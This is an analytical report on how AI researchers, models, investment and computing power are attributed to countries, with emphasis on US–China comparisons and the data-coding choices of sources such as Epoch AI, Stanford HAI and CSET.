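In 2019, China led the United States by 29 to 20 when authors were assigned to the country of their first degree, but trailed by 59 to 11 when they were assigned to the country where they worked. By 2025, China led on both measures, by four to one on first degrees but only by 37 to 32 on workplaces.

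The share of authors working in the United States fell, but their number rose. The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and roughly 5,300 in 2025. If the number of authors grew as fast as the number of papers, about twice as many worked in the United States in 2025 as in 2019, and about twelve times as many worked in China. MacroPolo's term for these authors, "top-tier researcher", therefore now covers a much larger group.

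MacroPolo describes 42 per cent of the 2022 authors as foreign nationals working in another country, down from 55 per cent in 2019. This wording goes beyond its data, because the tracker used first degrees, not citizenship. A Chinese citizen who took a first degree at MIT and stayed in Boston would count as an American working in the United States.

Chinese-educated researchers are a large share of those working in the United States. In 2019 they were 27 per cent of authors there, while those with American first degrees were 31 per cent. By 2022 the Chinese-educated group was slightly larger, at 38 per cent to 37 per cent, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. The Economist puts both groups at about 35 per cent in 2025.

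NeurIPS authors are only a proxy for the people who build frontier models. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many of America's best researchers work in labs that publish little. It also found that 15 per cent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That is much lower than the conference figure of 35 per cent, but the 483 included marketing, design and management staff. On a leaked list of researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab", half were described as coming from China. The Chinese-educated share therefore seems to vary widely between labs, so a conference average can't be applied to any one of them.

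### How many go back

Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

The Economist's figures on returning look very different. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 12 per cent were back in China in 2019 and 28 per cent in 2025. Both sets of figures can be right, because Sheehan and Zhuang followed the same people over time, while The Economist took a new group of authors from each conference. Its method also misses people who join secretive American labs and stop publishing, while those who return to Chinese universities have good reason to keep submitting papers. The 28 per cent is therefore probably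 too high for Chinese researchers as a whole.

The Carnegie figure may come too early to show how many researchers will eventually return. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, a small data project covering about 11,000 researchers, finds that people who return tend to do so seven to ten years after their PhD. Anyone in the 2019 sample who was still a student then would not yet have reached that point.

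A head count also gives every departure equal weight. The ten who went to China included two company founders, two leaders at large technology firms and five professors. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his PhD at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. In 2023 he returned to China and founded Moonshot AI. A count by first degree would have credited him to China throughout, while a count by workplace had him in the United States in 2019 and has him in China now.

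### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

People who think China no longer needs to get researchers back from abroad often cite DeepSeek. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes its team as "entirely educated in China". According to The Economist, none of the core contributors to R1, the model that made the company famous in January 2025, had a foreign degree.

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used the OpenAlex catalogue to look up the 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 (55 per cent) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 (24 per cent) had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

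An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) added two papers, including the one on DeepSeek's V4 model, and raised the number of authors to 356. The share who had been only at Chinese institutions was almost unchanged, at 145 of 271, or 53.5 per cent. Eighty had been affiliated with an American institution.

The difference from The Economist's account is partly because the two studies counted different things. A person can spend a year at an American university without taking a degree, and R1's core contributors are a much smaller group than all the authors. But part of the difference is probably error. Many Chinese names are spelled the same when romanised, so a catalogue can easily merge two people's careers into one.

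The first study's list of American institutions gives good reason to suspect this. It includes Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and a fuel-cell maker. The study places Minghua Zhang at Stony Brook University for more than a decade, and a well-known atmospheric scientist there has the same name. It also lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as having moved back and forth between China and the United States, although his publicly known career, from Zhejiang University to an investment fund in Hangzhou, was in China.

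In the first study, 31 people had written all five papers, and 14 of them had only Chinese affiliations. In the update, 31 people had written all seven. These should be the same people, since anyone who wrote all seven must also have written the first five, yet the update lists only ten of them with only Chinese affiliations. A change in the catalogue's records is a more likely explanation than four senior staff gaining foreign affiliations in little more than a year.

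Merging two people's records can add countries to a career but can't remove any, so the true share of DeepSeek authors who never worked or studied abroad is probably higher than 55 per cent. The same mistake would distort the finding that authors with American ties are the most accomplished, averaging 4,108 citations each in the update. If the catalogue confuses a young engineer with an American professor of the same name, the engineer gains both an American affiliation and the professor's citations.

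The update also reports that 70.3 per cent of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China, and it concludes that American institutions train researchers who leave. The sample can't support that conclusion because everyone in it wrote papers for a Chinese company. Most of them were therefore likely to end up in China, and researchers who stayed at Google or Stanford had almost no chance of being included. To find out how many researchers leave, an analyst has to start with people in the United States and follow them, as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

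### Host country or country of origin

Suppose a researcher with a Chinese first degree works on a strong model at a company in California. The argument for crediting the United States is that she might have achieved much less without the company's money, chips and colleagues. In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Simon (2026) says the American advantage lies in the whole system, which attracts talented people from everywhere, keeps them and uses their skills productively.

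The argument for crediting China with a researcher who moved to the United States is that Chinese schools and universities trained her, and the United States received a skilled adult without paying for her first twenty years. She may also move back, whereas a data centre can't move. Even if she stays, she may work with people in China.

In the PCT data, 30.9 per cent of patents with inventors in the United States had at least one immigrant inventor. Among the most cited 5 per cent of these patents, the share was 41.3 per cent. The share was also higher among the most cited patents in nineteen other countries, although the difference in South Korea was not statistically significant.

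Team size could explain much of this gap, which looks like strong evidence that immigrants make inventions better. If 18 per cent of inventors are foreign and teams form at random, a team of two has a 33 per cent chance of including a foreigner, and a team of three has a 45 per cent chance. That 12-point difference is slightly larger than the gap in the American data. If the most-cited patents come from teams with one more member, the figures would look the same even if immigrants added nothing special.

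Team size is harder to use as an explanation for China, where 6.7 per cent of all patents and 16.8 per cent of the most-cited ones had a foreign inventor. Only about 3 per cent of inventors there were foreign, so for team size alone to explain the difference, the most-cited patents would need an average of six inventors, compared with two for all patents. Foreign inventors in China may well have contributed something extra, or many of them may have worked in the laboratories of foreign companies, which had other advantages.

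These figures show that immigrants are a large part of the host country's best teams, so the host would lose a good deal if they left. The figures don't show what the same people would have invented if they had stayed at home, which the host's claim depends on.

Some evidence suggests that the country of origin benefits even when nobody returns. US-based inventors with Chinese citizenship appeared on 13.5 per cent of all patents that people in the United States made jointly with people abroad, and on 24.2 per cent of those made with people in China. For Indian citizens, the figures were 10.4 and 30.7 per cent. Migrants from both countries worked unusually often with people at home. Canadians and Britons did not, perhaps because Americans already work readily with people in those countries. But working together doesn't prove that knowledge flows back. Kerr (2008) and Agrawal and colleagues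 (2011) used inventors' names to study this and found relatively weak evidence that it does, with stronger effects for the most valuable inventions.

Frontier capability today is better credited to the host country, because building a model takes people and chips in the same organisation, and the researcher's employer provides both. Researchers abroad matter to their country of origin mostly for its future capability, and how much they matter depends on how many return. About 11 per cent of all NeurIPS authors in 2025 had a Chinese first degree and worked in the United States. If all of them moved to China, the share of authors working there would rise from 37 to about 48 per cent, and the US share would fall from 32 to about 21 per cent. At the pace that Sheehan and Zhuang observed, only about one percentage point would move in six years.

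People who never leave have changed the balance far more. About 37 per cent of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees worked in China in 2019, and 68 per cent did in 2025. Counting by origin or by workplace gives the same result for a researcher who was born, educated and employed in one country, so the choice between them matters less each year for China. It still matters a great deal for the United States, where about two-thirds of NeurIPS authors took their first degree elsewhere.

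## Assigning models and labs to countries

Patent records normally include an owner, and papers their authors' employers. But an AI company can release a model without a paper or a list of authors, so analysts who assign models to countries mostly go by the organisation that built them. Many start from the same database, run by Epoch AI, so Epoch's choices affect a large share of the published counts of American and Chinese models.

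### What makes a model "notable"

Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, covers 3,731 models, of which 1,128 count as notable. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model needs reliable documentation, and somebody must have trained it, not just described it. To be notable, it must also meet at least one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost of over $1 million in 2023 prices, or at least 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
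- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time on a task of real interest, usually according to a benchmark (a standard test);
- equivalent historical significance;
- equivalent importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

The cost threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model so far. If that model cost $500 million, a new one would have to cost $5 million to qualify on cost alone. The user threshold favours large countries and widely spoken languages. Only about 1.1 million people speak Estonian, so even an excellent model for Estonian speakers would have almost no chance of reaching a million monthly users.

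The Epoch AI page that introduces the dataset gives the citation threshold as 1,000, not 5,000. The difference hardly matters for models from 2025, which have had little time to be cited, but it could change the totals for earlier years.

Staff discretion is reasonable because good benchmarks are often missing. Epoch AI counts GraphCast, a weather model, as state of the art because it did well in comparisons on a weather database, although no standard benchmark existed. But the staff can only judge models they have heard of. They try to add the most prominent releases within days, but others may take months.

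### Three descriptions of one country rule

The country field in Epoch AI's database lists the country or countries of the organisations that developed each model. It also has a "Multinational" label for organisations associated with several countries.

Stanford HAI uses this database for its counts but describes a different rule, which it also applies to papers. Every country with at least one author's institution gets full credit for the model. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) also uses Epoch AI's data and describes the rule in two ways on one page. One refers to the authors' "primary organization", and the other includes all the institutions where the authors work.

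The wording would affect which country Plover is assigned to, because its lab has its headquarters in country A and most of its researchers in country B. Plover would be assigned to A under a rule based on the organisation. Under a rule based on authors, it would be assigned to both countries if the office in B counts as an institution, but only to A if "institution" means the whole company.

In practice, the organisation's country probably determines where most models are assigned. Epoch AI has a country for 98 per cent of its models but a list of authors for only 73 per cent. For the remaining 27 per cent, which include some of the strongest models, nobody can check where the authors work.

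### Fifty American models and thirty Chinese

Stanford HAI's count for 2025 credits 50 models to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea, and one each to Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. These add up to 89 credits for 95 models, so at least six models must come from places the chart leaves out or have no country in the data.

South Korea's third place depends on one company, LG AI Research, which made four notable models that year. OpenAI made 19 and Anthropic 7, partly because OpenAI releases models more often, but their best models of 2025 were close in ability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score for many benchmarks, GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, with overlapping margins of error.

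The totals for recent years also change considerably after publication. For 2024, Stanford HAI (2025) reported 40 American models, 15 Chinese and 3 European. The 2026 edition reports 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025 and says that output fell in every major region that year, so its revised 2024 totals must be higher than those figures. The Chinese total for 2024 has therefore more than doubled since it was first published. Comparing the 15 in the 2025 edition with the 30 in the 2026 edition would wrongly suggest that China's output doubled in 2025.

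Late additions to the database are the most likely reason. LongCat-2.0, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights, came out on 29 June 2026, but according to Our World in Data's *data-diff* (2026), it was added to that site's data only between 19 and 30 August. Stanford HAI copied the database on 12 February 2026, six weeks after the end of the year it was counting, so the figures for 2025 will probably rise too. If the previous year's pattern repeats, China's will rise by a larger proportion.

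Counts of "large-scale" models are no more stable. These are models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs), which costs at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. An Epoch AI chart to September 2025 shows 320 American models and 169 Chinese ones, and gives China's share as a quarter. In Our World in Data's figures for August 2026, China has 203 out of 527, or 39 per cent. The two sources must include different models, because new releases could not have lowered the world total from above 600 in the earlier chart to 527.

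### Weighting models by compute

A simple count gives a minor release the same weight as the strongest model in the world. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, an American lab, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. That is 5,000 times the threshold for a large-scale model and about 120 times the estimate for China's DeepSeek-V3.2, but each model adds one to its country's total.

In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the training compute of the notable models instead of counting them. He divides the compute of a model with several countries equally among them, which is fractional counting applied to models. On this measure, the United States and China account for nearly all of the compute.

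Four models from 2025 show how much weighting by compute can change a country's share. Grok 4 and GPT-5 are American, and Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2 are Chinese, so a simple count gives each country half. But Epoch AI estimates that the American pair used 5.66 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the Chinese pair 0.19 × 10²⁶, which gives the United States 97 per cent of the total.

Most of that depends on Grok 4, and Epoch AI labels its estimate for that model "speculative", meaning that it could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. If the true figure were 30 times lower, the American share would be 81 per cent. The United States would still lead easily, but its exact share is very uncertain.

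Poleg's method also leaves out every model without a compute estimate. Epoch AI has estimates for only 38 per cent of the models in its database, and lists the compute of Google's Gemini 3 Pro as unknown. One of the strongest models of 2025 therefore adds nothing to any country's total, whether or not the analyst would have split it between two countries.

### Google DeepMind

DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its American AI group, to form Google DeepMind. The combined lab has its headquarters in London and research centres in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Switzerland, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article on doc.surf. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is American.

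Epoch AI has coded the lab's models in three ways:

| Models | Date of the data | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher and Chinchilla, from before the merger | around the end of 2025 | United Kingdom |
| Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 | around the end of 2025 | United Kingdom and United States |
| Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 | mid-2026 | United States |

A sensible explanation for the difference between the first two rows is that Gopher and Chinchilla came from DeepMind alone, while Gemini came from a lab that also included Google's American researchers. The change in the last row is harder to explain, because it affects the same models. The later table, published by Epoch AI with a note on GPT-4's long lead, lists Gemini 3 Pro as American only. Epoch AI's *Changelog* doesn't mention any change to the country field, but in May 2026 its latest entry was from July 2025.

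How models are assigned to countries affects what people can say about the frontier. In a comparison of the United States and China, Epoch AI wrote that every frontier model since 2023 "has been developed in the United States". The accompanying table assigns its highest-scoring model, Gemini 3 Pro, to both Britain and the United States. Under the same full counting, a British minister could have said that Britain had helped to develop the highest-scoring model in the world.

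Stanford HAI includes DeepMind's work in Google's 12 notable models for 2025 and credits Britain with only one. If DeepMind counts as a British institution, this doesn't fit Stanford HAI's stated rule, because Gemini has many authors in London. Either Epoch AI had already removed Britain from the country field for the Gemini models by February 2026, or Stanford HAI simplified that field itself.

If all 12 of Google's models came from Google DeepMind, the totals could look like this:

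| Treatment of Google's 12 models | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| American only, as published | 50 | 30 | 1 |
| One credit for each country | 50 | 30 | 13 |
| Half a credit for each country | 44 | 30 | 7 |
| British only, by the lab's headquarters | 38 | 30 | 13 |

The United States stays ahead of China in every row, but Britain moves from a tie for fourth place to third, ahead of South Korea. The choice could change British policy more than American policy, because a government with one notable model might conclude that it had no frontier industry to protect or regulate.

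### Eight models under three rules

Applying the rules to real models shows where the rules differ. The research locations below are approximate because labs rarely publish where each contributor worked.

| Model | Epoch AI's country | Lab's headquarters | Main research location | Ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | UK | UK | UK | US |
| LLaMA-65B (2023) | US | US | France | US |
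| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | UK and US, later US | UK | UK and US | US |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | US | US | US | US |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | US | US | US | US |
| Mistral Medium 3 (2025) | France | France | France | France |
| Qwen3-Max (2025) | China | China | China | China |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | China | China | China | China |

With half a credit each to Britain and the United States for the research on Gemini 3 Pro, the totals are:

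| Country | By headquarters | By research location | By ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 2.5 | 5 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| France | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These totals show which countries gain from each rule. They don't measure the size of each country's industry, because the set deliberately includes several cross-border cases. American companies own large laboratories abroad, so the United States has its highest total under the ultimate-parent rule. The Chinese labs in the set do most of their work in China, and China's total is the same under every rule. The ultimate-parent rule still needs a definition of a parent's country. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, runs its business from Hangzhou, but its ultimate parent is registered in the Cayman Islands.

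Most of LLaMA-65B's authors worked at Meta's laboratory in Paris, but Epoch AI assigns the model to the United States because it lists the developer as Meta AI. Chinchilla also came from a European laboratory with an American owner, but that laboratory, DeepMind, had kept its own name and head office, and Epoch AI assigns the model to Britain. The two assignments therefore depend on how the American owners organised their laboratories.

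The research location turned out to be a useful indicator of future capability. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who co-wrote the LLaMA paper, left Meta in 2023 to found Mistral in Paris with Arthur Mensch, who had worked at DeepMind. A count by headquarters or parent company in early 2023 would not have shown that France had people who could start such a company.

### Mistral and the nationality of money

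Mistral is French by its headquarters, main research location and ultimate parent, but much of its funding is foreign. The American venture capital firms Lightspeed and Andreessen Horowitz were early backers, and Nvidia and Microsoft invested later. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, of which €1.3 billion came from ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, in return for a stake of about 11 per cent.

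None of these investors had a majority, so an analyst who traces Mistral's ownership upwards stops at Mistral. The ultimate-parent rule gives the same result for a company with only local shareholders and one with many foreign shareholders, as long as no single owner controls either company.

CSET applies its head-office rule to both investors and the companies they fund. It uses the nationality recorded for each company in Crunchbase, a commercial database, and gives a venture capital fund the nationality of the firm that manages it. It therefore counts ASML's money as Dutch and Lightspeed's as American. This is practical because a firm's address is usually public, unlike its list of investors.

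The rule's main omission is who invested in the fund. Suppose a Californian fund raises $60 million from a Gulf state and $40 million from American pension funds, then invests all of it in a French lab. CSET's method records $100 million of American investment in France. That figure is right for studying who chose the lab and who is likely to sit on its board, but it doesn't show that a Gulf government might have influence over the fund.

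CSET also tracks only equity investment in privately held companies. When Alphabet pays for DeepMind's researchers and chips out of its own revenue, no outside investor buys shares, so the spending isn't counted. A British lab that raised £50 million from a venture fund would add more to Britain's investment total than DeepMind does in a typical year. State grants and loans aren't counted either, which lowers the totals for countries whose governments support AI in those ways.

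When a deal's price is undisclosed, CSET estimates it using the median for deals in the same country and year and at a similar stage. The location of a company's headquarters can therefore affect the estimated amount as well as the country it is credited to. If a start-up moves from a country where the median deal is $5 million to one where it is $15 million, the estimate for its next undisclosed deal triples, even if the investors pay the same price.

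Foreign suppliers don't appear in these figures. Mistral trained its first model with help from CoreWeave, an American cloud company, and from the operators of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. CoreWeave and Leonardo both used Nvidia's chips. Like Plover's owner, Mistral could direct its own research and still depend on companies abroad to carry it out.

### Manus

Manus moved between countries so quickly that the country it is assigned to depends as much on the date as on the rule. The Chinese entrepreneur Xiao Hong founded the company behind the agent in 2022, and its team worked mainly in China when the agent came out in March 2025. The company moved its head office to Singapore that summer, and Meta announced its purchase of the company in December. The sale fell through in 2026 after China prohibited it.

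The table assumes that the company kept its base in Singapore after the sale collapsed.

| Rule | March 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Under Meta | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | China | Singapore | Singapore | Singapore |
| Where most staff work | China | Singapore | Singapore | Singapore |
| Ultimate parent | China | Singapore | United States | Singapore |

None of the three rules would have told an analyst in April 2026 that China could stop the sale. A rule based on where the founders first built the product would have done so. Such a rule has its own problem, because it never expires. It would still call Manus Chinese in twenty years, even if nobody from the original team worked there. (The legal tests that governments use to decide a company's nationality are a separate matter.)

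The Manus case could also distort investment data. CSET counts acquisitions and dates each deal by its announcement. Unless someone later corrected the entry, the purchase would appear as $2 billion of American investment in Singapore in 2025, although the parties undid the sale the following year. An analyst who relied on the company's current address could also misclassify earlier deals, counting money invested in Manus while it was in China as investment in Singapore.

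Counts of notable models would probably miss Manus. At its launch, the agent relied on Anthropic's Claude and on versions of Alibaba's Qwen that the Manus team had trained further. The team was skilled at getting existing models to plan and carry out long tasks. That skill was worth $2 billion to Meta, but it wouldn't have enabled China, Singapore or the United States to build a frontier model from scratch.

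### National models built on foreign weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them. A team elsewhere can then fine-tune the model, continuing its training on a smaller dataset, and release the result under a new name. This costs far less than pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from huge amounts of text.

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. Two days later, by Epoch AI's dates, the London company Stability AI released Stable Beluga 2, a fine-tuned version of the largest Llama 2 model. Epoch AI assigns Llama 2 to the United States and Stable Beluga 2 to Britain.

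To make Stable Beluga 2, Stability AI's team trained Meta's Llama 2 further on about 600,000 examples. If each example had 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the team went through them three times, that makes 1.8 billion tokens, compared with the 2 trillion Meta used to train Llama 2. The two models are the same size, so each token takes about the same amount of compute, and the British stage would have added less than 0.1 per cent to the total. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Stable Beluga 2 scores 116.6 and Llama 2 scores 113.6, with margins of error far wider than the difference.

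Rules based on headquarters, research location or parent can't show whether a model was built on another one, because they apply only to the organisation that released the final model. Epoch AI's database has a separate field for the base model, which is filled in for 709 models, or 19 per cent of the total. An analyst could use that field to exclude these models or list them separately. But a blank entry may mean either that the developers started from scratch or that nobody outside the organisation knows what they used.

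Dividing credit by compute would give too little to countries that adapt foreign models. The government-backed programme AI Singapore makes the SEA-LION models for the languages of South-East Asia. It trained the first version from scratch, but has since built versions on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Almost all the credit for these later versions would go to the United States or China. Yet AI Singapore's additional training, though a small share of the total, may be what makes them useful to someone who needs good Thai or Burmese.

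A national total should count adapting a model separately from building one, because they take different skills. If borders closed, Singapore would still have its copies of SEA-LION, and its engineers could keep improving them. But they would need far more compute, and experience with pre-training at a much larger scale, to replace the foreign models SEA-LION is built on. Singapore's access to better base models depends on foreign companies continuing to publish them.

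In 2025, South Korea's government chose five teams to compete to build a national AI model and required each to develop its own. Naver Cloud's model was entirely South Korean by headquarters, staff and ownership, but the government eliminated the company in January 2026, partly because it had used weights from the Chinese model Qwen for the component that processes images.

Models built on foreign ones can also distort totals weighted by compute. Epoch AI defines a model's training compute as the sum of pre-training and fine-tuning. Taken literally, this definition would include Meta's compute in the entry for a British model built on Llama 2. If both models were in Poleg's data, his method would count Meta's compute twice, once for the United States and once for Britain.

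## Assigning computing power to countries: location, operator, owner and user

A single chip can have links to four countries: the one it is in, and the home countries of the company that runs the data centre, the company that owns the chip and the lab that uses it. This makes it harder to assign compute to a country. Compute should otherwise be easier to assign than models, because chips stay where they are installed, while anyone with a copy of a model's weights can send them abroad over the internet.

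Suppose a Singaporean firm buys 20,000 H100 chips and installs them in Malaysia. An American cloud company runs the site and rents all of its capacity to a Chinese lab.

| Measure | What it records | Country credited |
|---|---|---|
| Location | where the chips are | Malaysia |
| Operator | who runs the data centre or sells its service | United States |
| Owner | who bought the chips | Singapore |
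| User | whose work the chips do | China |

The gap between territory and headquarters appears throughout the industry. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements. They link Swiss companies to nine positions in the chain, but production on Swiss territory to only one. Vietnam hosts four positions, though Vietnamese companies hold only one. They add that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government has control.

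### Adding up different chips

A new AI chip can do many times the work of an old one, so a plain count of chips means little. Most analysts convert chips to H100-equivalents, using the method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak rate of that chip ÷ peak rate of an Nvidia H100)

The peak rate is the number of calculations a chip can do per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI. Google's TPUv7 chip can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If a chip can't work with 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses its rate for 16-bit numbers.

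The gap between countries can depend on the unit used to measure computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives totals in two units for the machines in its dataset as of March 2025.

| Located in | 16-bit operations per second | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 850,000 |
| China | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 110,000 |
| European Union | 0.56 × 10²⁰ | 50,000 |

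The United States leads China by 4.8 to 1 in the first column and by 7.7 to 1 in the second. Both columns cover the same machines, so the ratios probably differ because more of the Chinese machines use chips that gain little or nothing from 8-bit arithmetic. The paper's text gives the lead as "almost 9 times", which matches neither column.

Peak rates are also a poor guide to how well chips run finished models, because running them depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times.

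Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and says it has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, which is a doubling every seven months (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). A newer figure from Epoch AI is lower, at about 2.5 times a year since 2024, but it measures the compute in chips sold each quarter rather than the accumulated stock, so the two figures are compatible. If sales keep growing at the lower rate, growth in the stock will slow to match it.

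At a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute is less than a year old, so national shares go out of date quickly. The chips in service when Pilz and colleagues finished their dataset in March 2025 probably make up no more than a fifth of those in service at the end of 2026.

### Location: AI supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on a single campus that, when it began operating, had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system. They used company announcements, existing lists and web searches to find about 500 such systems from 2019 to early 2025, and looked up each one's chips, owner and location. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the systems' total performance and China about 15 per cent, measured in 16-bit operations.

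The dataset contains only 10 to 20 per cent of the capacity that fits the definition. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. It probably covers public systems better than private ones, because governments are more open about their machines than companies are.

Because so much is missing from the data, adding one large system can change the shares noticeably. China's recorded share rose from about 20 per cent at the start of 2019 to 40 per cent at the start of 2022, then fell to 15 per cent. Pilz and colleagues can't tell whether the rise was real or came from gaps in the data.

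They consider the current shares fairly reliable because they checked them against other evidence. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used similar data from Epoch AI, are more cautious and treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. If the dataset has captured 20 per cent of American capacity but only 10 per cent of Chinese capacity, the true totals would be 4.25 million and 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The American lead would then be about 4 to 1, half the ratio in the dataset but still large.

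Counting data centres is a much worse method. Stanford HAI reports that the United States hosts 5,427 of them, more than ten times as many as any other country, but many data centres contain few or no AI chips. Even large AI sites differ greatly in computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, although each counts as one data centre.

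### Location: cloud regions

Cloud companies keep the number of chips at each site secret, but they have to tell customers what they can rent and where. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) used this information to make a census in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. In October 2023 they went through the websites of three American providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and recorded which Nvidia chips were on offer in each cloud region, a cluster of linked data centres near one city.

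Of the 187 regions, 101 had at least one of the chips on their list. The table shows how many regions offered each type.

| Chip on offer | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of those tracked | 22 | 27 | 52 |
| V100 (2017) | 17 | 19 | 45 |
| A100 (2020) | 18 | 9 | 21 |
| H100 (2023) | 8 | 0 | 1 |

China ranks first if every region with a suitable chip counts equally. Of the nine regions with H100s, the United States has eight and China has none. Counting only H100 regions is the better guide to frontier capability, because the H100 was the best chip available for training large models in 2023.

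Neither row shows how many chips there are. A region where ten customers can rent an H100 counts the same as one where a lab can rent 50,000. The researchers interviewed ten experts, including three from large cloud companies. None would or could give numbers, but most thought that American regions had more chips of each type. The census also left out Google's own chips and all private clusters, so it missed much of the hardware behind the strongest models.

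The OECD has since adopted the same method, described in *The geography of AI compute*. It is inexpensive, and anyone can check the results. For a small country, it can show whether a local company can rent a modern AI chip within the country's borders, which is useful information that totals in H100-equivalents can't provide.

### Location: customs records

The newest location figures come from Epoch AI, which combined customs records from around the world with estimates of domestic production to work out where AI chips have gone. In October 2026 it reported that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Pilz and colleagues found similar shares using a completely different method, so a large error in the American share is less likely.

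Customs records from the two sides of a border don't always agree. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. An analyst who relied on Malaysia's records would assign to Malaysia about $3.2 billion of servers that had apparently gone to China.

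Some chips in the trade figures aren't running anywhere. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a November 2026 Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. An H200 has the same peak rate as an H100, so this would be about 600,000 H100-equivalents. Under a strict location rule, these chips count towards Hong Kong's total even though they are idle there, and they don't count towards the mainland's until they cross the border.

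### Operator: cloud regions again

The Oxford team repeated its census in 2025, adding three European providers, and found AI chips in 132 regions. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) separate three levels: the territory where the compute is located, the nationality of the provider, and the nationality of the chip supplier. The table combines location figures from ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* with provider figures from The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*.

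| Rule | United States | China | Europe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the region (for Europe, the EU) | 26 | 22 | 27 | 57 |
| Nationality of the provider | 87 | 39 | 6 | 0 |

Both rows cover the same 132 regions. The European Union contains 27 of them and the United States 26, but American companies run 87 and European companies 6. At least 61 of the American-run regions must therefore be outside the United States, and at least 21 of the regions in the European Union must have an American or Chinese provider.

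The last column contains a zero because the census covers only nine companies, all from the United States, China or Europe. A Japanese or Indian provider could not appear in it, however large. The nine companies have about 70 per cent of the world market. ITPro notes that smaller local providers may contribute a meaningful amount in their home countries.

The third level is the supplier of the chips. American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, so assigning computing power by chip designer would credit almost all of it to the United States.

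### Operator: 775 data-centre projects

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) look beyond the big cloud companies to examine how often a foreign government might claim legal authority over a data centre through the company that runs it. In 2024 they searched for data centre projects in 193 countries, starting with an AI search tool and checking the sources by hand. They found 775 projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, with about $360 billion of existing and planned investment.

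A company counts as an operator if it runs the data centre or provides cloud services from it. The table shows percentages, and some columns don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Operator | All projects | Investment, all projects | AI projects | Investment, AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18 | 48 | 27 | 56 |
| Chinese, in China or abroad | 8 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
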